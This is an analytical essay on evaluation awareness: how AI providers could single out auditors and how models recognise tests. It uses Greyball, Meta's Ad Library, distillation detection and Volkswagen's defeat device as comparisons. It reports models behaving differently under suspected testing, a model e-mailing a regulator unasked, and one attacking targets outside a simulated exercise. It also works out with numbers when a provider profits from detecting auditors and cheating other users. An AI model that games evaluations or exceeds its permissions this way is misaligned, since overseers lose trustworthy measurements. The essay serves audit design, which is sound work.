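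Each signal is weak by itself. Suppose one session in a thousand is an audit, and auditors are ten times as likely as users to have a new account. Then only about 1% of sessions from new accounts are audits. Two more signals of the same strength would raise the odds to about even if all three were independent, but signals often aren't. For example, a new account never has a long history, so the missing history adds almost nothing once the provider knows the account is new.

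Linking accounts helps the provider more, just as pooling visits helped investigators expose ad fraud. If 20 accounts on the same card all ask the same odd question in one week, somebody has almost certainly coordinated them. They could still belong to a class with an assignment or a company trying out a chatbot. But once the provider identifies an auditor behind one account, it can suspect the other 19 and search its logs for sessions that looked normal at the time.

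### Greyball

On 5 December 2014, a regulator from Portland, Oregon, booked four Uber rides within half an hour at a concert hall, and all four drivers cancelled. Uber had just started operating in Portland without a permit, and officials were posing as passengers to build a case against it. The public did not learn why the drivers cancelled until March 2017, when *How Uber Deceives the Authorities Worldwide*, an article in The New York Times, described a tool called Greyball. The article was based on documents and interviews with four current and former Uber employees.

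Uber tried to identify officials before they could catch a driver. It drew a boundary on its map around government offices and watched for people there who kept opening and closing the app. It checked whether a user's credit card came from an institution such as a police credit union. Officials sometimes bought dozens of phones to create separate accounts, so Uber employees went to local electronics shops and looked up the device numbers of the cheapest models. The company had at least a dozen such signals, and if Uber was still unsure, employees searched social media. Uber then tagged the account, and the app showed its owner fake cars or no cars.

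Uber later admitted to the city that it had tagged 17 accounts in Portland. The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) identifies 16 of them as government officials' accounts. Only three of the 17 account holders requested rides during those two weeks, and Uber denied 29 of their requests.

If the remaining account belonged to an ordinary customer, 94% of the tags were correct. That is very accurate, since officials must have been a small share of Uber's users. Combining many signals and having employees check doubtful cases probably helped. But the figure covers only one city, and it doesn't show how many officials Uber failed to tag.

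Uber said the Greyball programme denied rides to people who broke its terms of service, including competitors, people who wanted to hurt drivers, and opponents who colluded with officials on stings. Employees told The New York Times that the practices had grown partly out of safety measures in France, India and Kenya, where taxi companies and workers had attacked Uber drivers. Engineers then realised that the same methods worked against law enforcement. On 8 March 2017, Uber's chief security officer said the company would no longer use Greyball against officials (Fortune, 2017).

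Portland also looked for signs that the practice had continued after April 2015, when Uber received a permit. City inspectors had hailed some drivers through the app, which would have let Uber choose whom to send. They had inspected others by walking up to cars waiting at the airport, where Uber could not choose the driver. The two groups failed inspections at similar rates and had similar ages and lengths of service. The bureau found no evidence of further evasion but noted that it could not prove there had been none. It also surveyed regulators elsewhere. Of the 17 agencies that replied, seven suspected that a ride-hailing company had used such software on them, and four said they had evidence.

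### Meta's Ad Library

Uber had to identify the inspectors, but a company can also prepare for an inspection if it knows only what inspectors look up. In December 2025, Reuters reported such a case at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, based on the company's internal documents.

Meta's Ad Library is a public database where anyone can search the ads on its platforms. In 2024, Japanese regulators were using it to judge how well Meta dealt with scam ads, and Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity. Its staff identified the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese users of the library searched most often to find scams. They repeatedly ran those searches and deleted fraudulent-looking ads from both the library and Meta's platforms. The documents describe the aim as making problematic content "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

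By the last week of the effort, staff were finding fewer than 100 such ads, and none in the final four days. Japan did not impose the verification rule, though possibly for other reasons. Meta then compiled keyword lists for other countries, meant to "mimic what regulators may search for".

Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that removing scam ads from the library was not misleading and that it was "disingenuous" to suggest otherwise. He said Meta removes these ads from its systems altogether, so fewer scam ads in the library means fewer on the platform. He added that user reports of scams had fallen by 50% in the past year and disputed that Meta had tried to stall or weaken regulation.

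Stone is right that the deletions also protected users, whereas Greyball only kept officials from getting rides. But search results can improve much more than the platform does. If a platform has 10,000 scam ads and 500 of them match the regulators' search terms, deleting those 500 removes 5% of the scams from the platform and 100% of them from the regulators' results. Sandeep Abraham, a former Meta fraud investigator, called the practice "regulatory theater". The fall in user reports is better evidence of a general improvement because it doesn't depend on search terms, although the figure is Meta's own and excludes unreported scams.

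An AI provider that knew which questions auditors ask could correct the model's answers to those questions without correcting its answers to closely related ones. Auditors and users who asked the same question would get the same answer, so comparing their answers would not expose the practice. To detect it, auditors would have to ask questions that the provider had not seen.

### Sorting ChatGPT accounts by age

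AI providers already draw conclusions about the people behind accounts and change their products accordingly. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) says that ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from how long the account has existed, when the person is usually active, how their use changes over time, and the age they gave. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics of the user's conversations as another signal. If the system predicts that the user is under 18, ChatGPT reduces content such as graphic violence, sexual or violent role play, and depictions of self-harm.

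If a new age prediction moves an adult's account to the teenage version, OpenAI emails the user and prompts them to verify their age with a selfie or an identity document. The account's settings also show which age category it is in.

Age prediction can mislead an auditor, even though nobody designed it to detect audits. OpenAI applies the teenage version of ChatGPT when it is unsure of someone's age or has incomplete information, and a new audit account has very little history. An auditor posing as a troubled adult could therefore test the teenage version without realising it, and wrongly report that adults get the same cautious answers. Predictions also change over time, so an account might switch versions during an audit. The auditor can guard against this by checking the account's age category before and after each session. OpenAI announced the system for ChatGPT's consumer plans, so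 it should not affect audits run through the company's API.

### Finding accounts that copy a model

Providers also look for groups of accounts that are secretly copying their models through *distillation*, which means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. AI companies routinely distill their own models but object when competitors do it without permission.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of nearly 700 per account. The accounts that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and sent identical traffic patterns at coordinated times. Anthropic used details attached to these accounts' requests to trace them to particular researchers at the company. Moonshot's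 accounts were harder to connect because they were of several types. In another case, a service that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed requests meant to copy Claude with other customers' requests.

Most of this would have been hard to spot from a single conversation. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. An ordinary customer might send such a prompt, but it became suspicious when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

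Providers have stepped up their defences since then. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) that OpenAI shuts down whole networks of linked accounts, sometimes tens of thousands of accounts in a week. These figures suggest that the companies can act on links between accounts at a large scale, but they don't measure how often the companies mistake other customers for copiers.

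Providers can establish that accounts belong together more easily than they can establish who controls them. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an attempt, first observed in July 2026, to extract the private reasoning that its models produce before they answer. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026) noted in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI offered no hard evidence for the link. A provider could likewise find an auditor's network of accounts and mistake it for one run by someone trying to copy its models.

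### Why an audit looks like copying

An auditor testing whether a chatbot treats men and women differently might open several hundred accounts and ask the same questions from each, changing only the user's gender. Identical wording makes the comparison fair, but it produces the repetitive, coordinated traffic that providers look for. Asking the model to explain its reasoning makes the audit look even more like that traffic, because Anthropic has built a detector for prompts that try to draw out a model's reasoning.

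Auditor agents that edit conversations may also look like copiers. An Anthropic support page says that editing earlier turns of a conversation is a common copying technique. Claude's reasoning is encrypted, but a user could get Claude to decrypt and print it by editing the text before it. Petri's rollback is different because it removes everything after the chosen point. But an auditor that rewrote an earlier message and kept the later turns would be doing much the same thing as a copier.

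Audits are usually far smaller, however. An auditor who asked 20 questions from each of 800 accounts would send 16,000 messages, about a thousandth of the traffic in the three campaigns that Anthropic described. A system that looked only for huge volumes would miss the audit, but one that looked for similar wording across linked accounts might catch it. The subjects often differ too. The three campaigns concentrated on abilities such as coding, reasoning and using software tools, whereas a safety audit may ask about suicide or weapons. Such an audit is less likely to look like copying, but it may set off the provider's checks for harmful use.

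Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because these were the most common routes to fraudulent accounts. Genuine researchers use some of the same routes, so Anthropic also learns more about who they are. The company shares technical indicators of copying with other AI companies and cloud providers, so an auditor whom one company mistakes for a copier could have trouble with several.

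Anthropic also said in February 2026 that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for copying the model without making the service worse for legitimate customers. If such a safeguard mistook an auditor for someone copying the model, the auditor might get worse answers than real users do and underrate the product, whereas a provider trying to cheat would want the auditor to overrate it.

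### Capability is not evidence of use

Providers therefore have the data to look for auditors, and OpenAI already gives some accounts a different version of ChatGPT. But the disclosures about age prediction and copying do not show OpenAI or Anthropic singling out auditors to give them different answers. In the Greyball and Ad Library cases, companies under pressure from regulators used this kind of knowledge, though neither case involved an AI model's answers.

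A lack of public cases would not be strong evidence that no AI provider singles out auditors. At least 50 people inside Uber knew about Greyball, and officials in Portland could see that drivers had cancelled their rides, yet the newspaper report came more than two years after those cancellations.

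## How a model recognises a test from the conversation

Unlike the provider, a target model has only the text of the conversation, which consists of the system prompt, the user's messages and the results of any tools it uses. This text is often enough for the model to recognise a test.

### What gives a test away

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes cues in the task from cues in the environment. The researchers work at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests whether models would sabotage safety research. In one of their scenarios, the target is asked to help make another model less likely to report wrongdoing. Few real users ask for that, so the request may make the target suspect a test even in a realistic environment.

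Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) lists other task cues, such as unusual authority, access to sensitive information and conflicting goals. An auditor can't always remove them. To find out whether a model would report fraud, for example, the auditor has to let it discover fraud, which an office assistant rarely does.

Environment cues come from everything the auditor invents around the task, including tool results, which it has to keep consistent with one another. For example, an auditor might list a report's size as two kilobytes and then return forty pages of text when the target opens it, which a real computer would not do. Souly and colleagues also found that an auditor with too little guidance could give the target suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake results. A *honeypot*, an opportunity to misbehave that the auditor plants, can be just as conspicuous if, say, the payroll password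 is in the first file the target opens.

A model can also recognise a test from how the conversation develops. Real users wander off the subject, repeat themselves and leave without saying goodbye. An auditor has to carry out a seed instruction in a limited number of turns, so its conversations tend to escalate steadily towards the behaviour it is testing. Its messages also come from a language model, which may write more neatly than a person in a hurry.

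### Three ways to measure recognition

The most direct way to find out whether a model recognises a test is to ask it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), an early study of the subject. They loaded a finished conversation into a model's context and asked whether it had been a test. The leading models of the time often knew. If half the conversations are tests, a model will be right about 50% of the time whether it guesses or always answers "test", so researchers also need to know how often it gives that answer about real conversations.

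Souly and colleagues used the same questions, and also showed models two transcripts side by side and asked which was more likely to be a test. The real transcripts came from AISI staff working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The researchers summarised each real task and had an auditor simulate a new session around it, so the two sets had the same tasks but different environments. Most of the models scored below the 50% expected from guessing, and the best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, scored only 62%.

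The same models did much better when the simulated session gave them a chance to sabotage safety research. Their explanations often mentioned that the situation was more sensitive than those in the real transcripts, so in this experiment the task was a stronger clue than the environment. Souly and colleagues point out that this need not spoil a test, because a model would be just as suspicious of the same task in real use. That argument works only if real users give the model such tasks, but many of the risks that auditors test for arise in jobs that nobody has yet given to AI.

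Researchers can also count how often a model says *unprompted*, in its answer or reasoning during a test, that it may be in one. This count has no chance level, so the natural comparison is the rate of such remarks in real use. The count gives a lower bound on recognition, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Researchers may also be unable to read everything the model writes. Souly and colleagues found no such remarks from GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning.

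The lower bound is rough, because a model that mentions a test doesn't always believe it is in one. Souly and colleagues counted any mention of a possible test, even a hypothetical one, and the models often went on to treat the situation as real. Rollback also complicates the count, because the last branch may contain no remark even though the target recognised the test in an earlier one. Souly and colleagues therefore report separate figures for the last branch, any branch, and the average over all branches.

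The *realism win rate* is the share of comparisons in which a judge model picks the audit transcript as more realistic than a real one. The rate is about 50% if the judge cannot tell them apart and 0% if it always spots the audit. The judge is often another copy of the target model, so the result reflects what the target itself could notice.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) argues that such prompted comparisons probably give closer to an upper bound on recognition. The judge knows that one transcript is a test and can read both in full. During an audit, the target has to consider unprompted whether it is being tested, with only part of the conversation to go on and no other transcript to compare it with.

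The gap between the two bounds can be very wide. In audits of GPT-5.5, Ahlqvist and colleagues found hardly any remarks about being tested, yet the win rate was only 1%, meaning that GPT-5.5 could nearly always identify the audit when asked. Some of its reasoning was hidden from the researchers, so they may have missed some remarks. Even so, a low count of remarks is weak evidence that a model has not recognised a test.

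### Realistic messages in an unrealistic story

To test whether machine-written messages made audits recognisable, one group of researchers gave Petri's auditor a tool for writing better ones. The tool used a *base model*, which has learned to continue text but has not been further trained to act as an assistant. The researchers showed the model many real user messages, each with a short description, and it then wrote new messages to fit the auditor's descriptions.

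They used the tool to run ten audits of each of five scenarios that test for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compared the results with 25 real conversations in which the user was in a strange or vulnerable situation. These came from WildChat, a public collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT.

The win rate for the opening message alone rose from 23% to 47%, so the judge could hardly tell the new openings from real ones. But the win rate for whole audits did not improve. The researchers found that the judge's explanations now cited unrealistic user behaviour less often, but still cited the harmful scenarios and the way the conversations escalated.

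When the judge mistakenly called the real conversation the test, it also often cited the harmful situation, but rarely an unrealistic user or an unnatural escalation. Harm therefore leads the judge to flag real and simulated conversations alike, whereas an implausible plot is a better sign of an audit. The experiment suggests that auditors would gain more from planning a believable sequence of events than from polishing each message, although it covered only one kind of scenario and a judge's explanation may not be the true cause of its verdict.

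### When the order of the transcripts matters

The win rate is also flawed, because it can depend on which transcript the judge model sees first. Another group of researchers ran ten Petri audits, half about resisting shutdown and half about tampering with oversight, and paired each with ten real conversations. They showed every pair in both orders. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the audit more realistic 30 to 43 percentage points more often when it came second. For Claude Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points. In one case, Sonnet 4.5 judged that a transcript looked like a carefully constructed evaluation when it came first, and like genuine research work when it came second.

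Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes this bias, but side-by-side comparisons can still make audits look more realistic than individual ratings do. The researchers also had the judges rate each transcript on its own, from 0 for certainly synthetic to 10 for certainly real. No audit received a higher average score than any real conversation, which implies a win rate of 0% for the audits. In the side-by-side comparisons, even with the order balanced, the win rate was 28% to 45% with Sonnet 4.5 as judge and 4% to 7% with Opus 4.5. An auditor who relied on Sonnet's comparisons could conclude that the audits were nearly indistinguishable from real use, although the same model rated them as clearly artificial when it saw one transcript at a time.

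It isn't clear which of these results is more relevant. Like a judge giving individual ratings, a target in an audit sees only one conversation, but nobody has asked it to rate anything. The study was small and used two judges from one company. The paper recommends the win rate only as one measure among several.

The win rate also depends on which real transcripts are used. If an auditor compares a simulated sabotage plot with a recipe request, the judge can separate them by subject without noticing anything artificial. OpenAI avoided this problem when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release. It took real coding sessions by its own staff, kept everything up to the last turn, and had the new model redo that turn with simulated tools. A judge picked the new version as the real one 42.6% of the time, which is much closer to chance than in ordinary Petri audits. But most of the material in those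 sessions was real, so the figure doesn't show that an invented scenario could do as well. Win rates are comparable only between studies that use similar judges and similar real transcripts.

### Recent models

Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the problem widely known in October 2025. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that the model had told safety researchers it thought they were testing it and would prefer them to be honest about what was happening. In Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The pre-release version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1% of cases, respectively.

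The newer model, Opus 4.5, mentioned tests less often than Sonnet 4.5, but this isn't necessarily progress. When the researchers asked both models directly, Opus 4.5 was slightly better at telling the sabotage scenarios from real use.

Later models do better still in direct comparisons. Ahlqvist and colleagues ran Petri in its ordinary form on 149 scenarios, with each target model as its own judge, and measured how often the model picked the audit as more realistic. The rate was 14% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5. In a separate run, the smaller and older Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the audit 66% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Yet it scored higher for voicing suspicion than Claude Opus 4.7, which picked the audit only 3% of the time in that run. A model that often mentions tests may be quick to suspect them without being good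 at identifying them.

Ahlqvist and colleagues also repeated the experiment with matched tasks, using the opening messages of 50 real Claude Code sessions. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 picked the simulated session as more realistic less than 20% of the time, even with the better of two techniques for making audits realistic. Earlier models had difficulty telling such sessions apart, so the newer ones may be better at detecting flaws in the environment. But the two studies used different simulations and different real sessions, which could account for part of the change.

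Test recognition has also begun to limit what outside testers are willing to conclude. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, said it could not properly assess Claude Opus 4.6's alignment, partly because of the model's strong evaluation awareness, according to a post by Ivanov. It reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when it had only three days for its tests, and decided that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way. Astra voiced awareness of the test in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at the maximum reasoning setting and 41.1% at a very high setting, where GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7%.

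The rates were much lower in OpenAI's simulation based on its staff's coding sessions. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original sessions, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%. Astra may recognise tests more often than its reasoning shows, because OpenAI found that it tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than Sol.

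OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's newest models on 17 November, continues the trend. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the report found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks it safe to assume that future Astra models will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. An increase in visible signs can't establish this, since the newer model may also be more willing to voice its suspicions. But it is a sensible assumption for anyone designing an audit, because an auditor cannot count on fooling the target.

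### Whether suspicion changes what models do

If a model behaves differently when it detects a likely test, it might be more careful because somebody is watching, or more reckless because it appears that nothing real can be harmed.

OpenAI says a model is *metagaming* when it reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it, and not only about the task. The term comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. OpenAI calls it *oversight gaming* when the model acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test. OpenAI checks for oversight gaming by having another model read the target's reasoning and judge whether thoughts about oversight led to the action. The company acknowledges that this method cannot establish cause, because the written reasoning may not show what determined the behaviour.

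Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they suspect a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, state that awareness of being in an evaluation has already influenced the results of alignment tests. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made audits more realistic, the score for concerning behaviour rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which is consistent with suspicion having made these models behave better in the less realistic audits.

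However, the more realistic audits also tended to place the harmful request inside routine work or build up to it gradually, while the ordinary audits of the same scenario stated the harm openly. Sonnet 4.6 complied with the subtler requests more often, in many cases after it had identified the problem in its reasoning. These requests may have been harder for it to refuse, whether or not it judged them to be real.

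GPT-5.5's score fell, which also seems to be due to the content of the audits. Much of its concerning behaviour in the ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps nobody had requested, such as e-mailing a regulator. It took these steps when it had found documented wrongdoing, had received a blunt order to stand down and could not reach a human. The realistic audits did not produce that combination.

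Other results suggest that suspicion has little effect on behaviour. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic rewrote scenarios and filtered out implausible behaviour by the auditor, and these changes cut voiced awareness in Claude models by a median of 47.3%. If these models had been behaving well only because they suspected a test, they should have misbehaved more after the changes. Most of the ten models tested misbehaved about as often as before. The main exception was unrequested drastic action, which became less common in several models, probably because they overlooked honeypots that were now less obvious. This is decent evidence about voiced suspicion, but Anthropic had no concrete evidence of how much the changes had reduced unvoiced suspicion.

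OpenAI's coding simulation supports the same conclusion and has the same limitation. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI left out sessions in which either model had voiced awareness, whereas it should have shrunk if Astra had done better only because it recognised the simulation more often. Both percentages are based on small counts, with 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks.

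An unrealistic test can also make a model look worse than it is. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Google's Gemini models by Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar, in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges to misbehave brought measured sabotage close to zero. Because the researchers made both changes, the result doesn't show how much of the earlier sabotage came from models treating the scenario as a game.

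A cleaner experiment would keep the scenario the same and change only whether the model believes it is real. Most of the comparisons above also changed the scenario, or could detect suspicion only when the model stated it. They give auditors good reason to distrust a reassuring result from a model that knew it was being tested, but they don't show how far wrong that result is or in which direction.

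### Real situations that look like tests

AISI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Everything was simulated. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise, for example by trying to get malicious code into other people's open-source software. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs.

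Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the results would be much weaker evidence that it would attack real targets. AISI did not yet know how much this suspicion had influenced Astra's actions and was running further experiments to find out.

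A model that mistakes a real system for a test can do real damage. According to OpenAI's account of the AISI tests, other developers' models went beyond their instructions in earlier security incidents after incorrectly stating that parts of their environment were simulated. An auditor therefore can't dismiss bad behaviour just because the model said it was in a test, since it might say the same thing in a real system and go ahead.

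Mistakes of this kind could outnumber correct suspicions, because real conversations are far more common than audits. Suppose a model voiced suspicion in 41% of audits, as Astra did in Apollo's tests, and in 0.76% of real sessions, the rate in OpenAI's original coding traffic. If one session in a thousand were an audit, only about 5% of the sessions in which the model voiced suspicion would be audits. The rest would involve real users, probably including a disproportionate number in unusual or dangerous situations, because their conversations most resemble a test.

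## When it pays to treat auditors differently

A provider that can recognise auditors still has to decide whether to treat them differently. If it treats its users well anyway, it has nothing to hide. If it could earn more by treating users badly, the decision depends on how much more it would earn, how much it would lose if an auditor noticed, and how likely any given session is to be an audit.

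### The threshold

Suppose that misbehaving towards one real user earns a provider g, and that misbehaving towards an auditor costs it L in fines, lawsuits and lost customers. Behaving well earns nothing extra. If p is the probability that a session is an audit, misbehaving earns on average:

(1 − p) × g − p × L

Behaving well pays when this is negative, which happens when:

p > g ÷ (g + L)

The gain can simply be money. *Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) describes a company that hosts AI models and charges by the token, a short piece of text. The company earns more if it fine-tunes a model to give needlessly long answers, as long as customers can't easily tell it from the advertised model. In an experiment with the small open model Qwen3-8B, every statistical test detected the change after about one answer. A company that auditors could catch this easily would have good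 reason to want to recognise them.

If such a company makes a profit of $10 per million tokens, a thousand unnecessary tokens earn it one cent. With a penalty of $10,000, the threshold is 0.01 ÷ 10,000.01, or about one in a million. The company then gains by behaving well towards anyone with more than a one-in-a-million chance of being an auditor.

An online shop that blocks bots has a much higher threshold. Suppose the shop loses $20 when it turns away a customer and ten cents when it lets in a bot. Blocking a visitor pays only if the probability that it is a bot exceeds 20 ÷ 20.10, or 99.5%. The provider can act on a very slight suspicion because mistaking a user for an auditor costs it only a cent. A detector that makes far too many mistakes for a shop could therefore still be useful to a provider that wants to hide something from auditors.

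### A worked example

For illustration, the gain is still $0.01 and the penalty $10,000, and one session in 100,000 is an audit, which is ten times the threshold rate. If a provider with no detector misbehaved in all 100,000 sessions, it would earn about $1,000 from users and lose $10,000 because of the audit, so it behaves well towards everyone.

Now give the provider a detector with a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags about 1,000 of the 99,999 users and misses the auditor 5% of the time. If the provider behaves well in flagged sessions and misbehaves in the rest, it earns on average:

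98,999 × $0.01 − 0.05 × $10,000 = $990 − $500 = $490

The audited system now benefits from misbehaving towards the 99% of users whom the detector doesn't flag, because the chance that an unflagged session is an audit has fallen to about one in two million, half the threshold.

Auditors can make this unprofitable with a better disguise. If the detector misses 9.9% of auditors, the expected penalty also reaches $990 and the provider breaks even.

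| Detector's true-positive rate | Earned from unflagged users | Expected penalty | Result per 100,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | $1,000 | $10,000 | −$9,000 |
| 95% | $990 | $500 | +$490 |
| 90.1% | $990 | $990 | $0 |
| 85% | $990 | $1,500 | −$510 |

If this provider recognises fewer than about 90% of auditors, it is again better off behaving well towards everyone. Auditors can therefore deter it even if it recognises most of them. But a 90% rate is not very hard for a detector to reach, and the best laboratory classifiers exceeded it against browsing agents that weren't trying to hide.

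Only about one flag in a thousand is correct in this example, but that hardly matters to the provider. It needs very few auditors among the unflagged sessions, and it can accept flagging many users to achieve that. A looser detector that caught 99% of auditors but flagged 20% of users would earn the provider about $700, more than the stricter one. Phishing sites make a similar tradeoff, which the Spartacus browser extension exploits.

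*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models people who game an automated decision, such as applicants who exaggerate their qualifications, as responding only to the rate at which the auditor catches them multiplied by the penalty. The same is roughly true here when audits are rare. Doubling either the penalty or the number of audits would raise the expected penalty with the 95% detector to $1,000, just enough to make good behaviour pay. In practice, extra audits may deter less than this because they also give the provider more sessions to link together.

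### The limit on any detector

How well a provider can recognise auditors depends on how much audit sessions differ from user sessions. The *total variation distance* measures this difference on a scale from 0, when the two kinds of traffic are identical, to 1, when no kind of session appears in both. It equals half the sum of the absolute differences between each kind of session's share of audit traffic and its share of user traffic.

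Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use this distance to work out how well any detector can tell AI-written text from human writing. The same inequality applies to auditors and users:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Suppose messages arrive at even intervals in 60% of audits and 20% of users' sessions, and the provider has no other clue. The distance is then 0.4. A detector that flags every evenly timed session has a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 20%, a gap of 40 percentage points. No other rule based on timing can widen the gap, because it would have to flag some unevenly timed sessions, which are more common among users, or skip some evenly timed ones, which are more common among auditors. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, makes the same point about student essays: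 a better algorithm can get closer to the limit but can't recover information that the evidence doesn't contain.

The break-even detector in the worked example had a gap of about 89 points, so if auditors keep the distance below 0.89, no detector with a 1% false-positive rate can make misbehaviour worthwhile. The provider could still accept more false positives and misbehave only towards the users who look least like auditors. The overall audit rate is ten times the threshold, so misbehaviour is worthwhile towards any recognisable group that is less than a tenth as common among audits as among users. For example, if every auditor opens a new account, the provider can safely cheat all its established customers, however natural the auditors' messages are. Auditors therefore need some sessions that resemble each large group of users, though they don't have to match the overall mix exactly.

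A provider that knows several sessions come from the same source can judge them together, which increases the distance. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account, which is easier to identify as a bot from many posts than from one. With the timing clue above, the distance rises from 0.4 for one session to 0.82 for ten and 0.95 for twenty, if the sessions are independent. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the general rule that reliable detection takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples, where δ is the distance for a single sample. An auditor who halves the distance for a single session can therefore run roughly four times as many linked sessions before the provider can reliably recognise the auditor.

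Real sessions are rarely independent. A customer who has automated some work will send evenly timed messages every time, so twenty sessions from that customer reveal little more than one. Schnell notes that extra evidence can't make the best possible detector worse but may not reduce its error to zero. The provider also has to know what audits look like. It has plenty of user traffic to study but may have few confirmed audits, unless the auditor's software is public and the provider can run it.

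### Inspection games

The auditor also chooses how often to audit. Game theorists study this as an *inspection game*, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone follows rules they could gain by breaking. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, trace the field to studies of arms control in the 1960s.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) starts with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger can pay the fare or travel without a ticket and risk a fine. The two options cost the same on average when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of €3 and a fine of €60, for example, that chance is 5%. This is the same threshold as before, because a fare dodger gains €3 if nobody checks and loses an extra €57 if somebody does, and 3 ÷ (3 + 57) is 5%.

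If inspectors check more often than this, everyone pays and some checks waste money. If they check less often, nobody has a financial reason to pay. At the equilibrium, a few passengers still dodge the fare, and their fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. In 1997, however, the city treasurer complained that inspectors were bringing in only about half of what they cost, even though Munich's rate of checking was close to the model's. According to Avenhaus, one reason was that regular fare dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check anyone, so the model's assumption of random checks did not hold for them.

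Avenhaus also shows that committing to a plan in advance can help an inspector. In a model of arms-control treaties where inspections sometimes raise false alarms, a state that has to guess the inspector's plan will sometimes cheat. If the inspector credibly announces a sufficiently strict plan first, the state complies. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) finds something similar for inspections spread over time: the inspected party behaves legally for as long as inspections remain. An auditor might therefore benefit from announcing how many audits it will run while keeping secret which sessions they are and when the last one will be.

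### Volkswagen's defeat device

Volkswagen's cars behaved differently when regulators tested them. American regulators test a car's emissions in a laboratory, where it runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. Volkswagen later admitted in a plea agreement with the US Department of Justice that, while it was developing a diesel engine for the American market in 2006, its supervisors realised the engine could not both meet a stricter limit on nitrogen oxides and attract enough customers. The company therefore used software that recognised the test and greatly weakened the emissions controls at other times. Some engineers objected, but a senior supervisor told them to continue and, in effect, not to get caught.

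*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, reconstructs the software from the engine computer's code and technical documents. When the car started, the software checked whether the engine's temperatures and the air pressure were within certain limits, which meant a test might be under way. It then compared the distance the car had covered, second by second, with up to ten profiles based on official tests. Once the distance no longer matched any profile, the software ruled out a test and switched to the dirtier mode. For some profiles, it also checked whether the steering wheel had turned by more than 20 degrees, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need steering. The researchers found a potential defeat device in 406 of the 926 versions of the code they examined.

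Contag and colleagues describe the software's errors as one-sided, because it treated a drive as a test until something ruled that out. This low threshold made sense because missing a test could expose the fraud, while mistaking a road drive for a test did Volkswagen little harm. But in 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and engineers suspected that the cars were staying in test mode too long and straining their exhaust systems. Volkswagen changed the software to start in road mode and used the steering wheel to recognise tests more precisely. It told customers that the update, released around 2014, would improve their cars.

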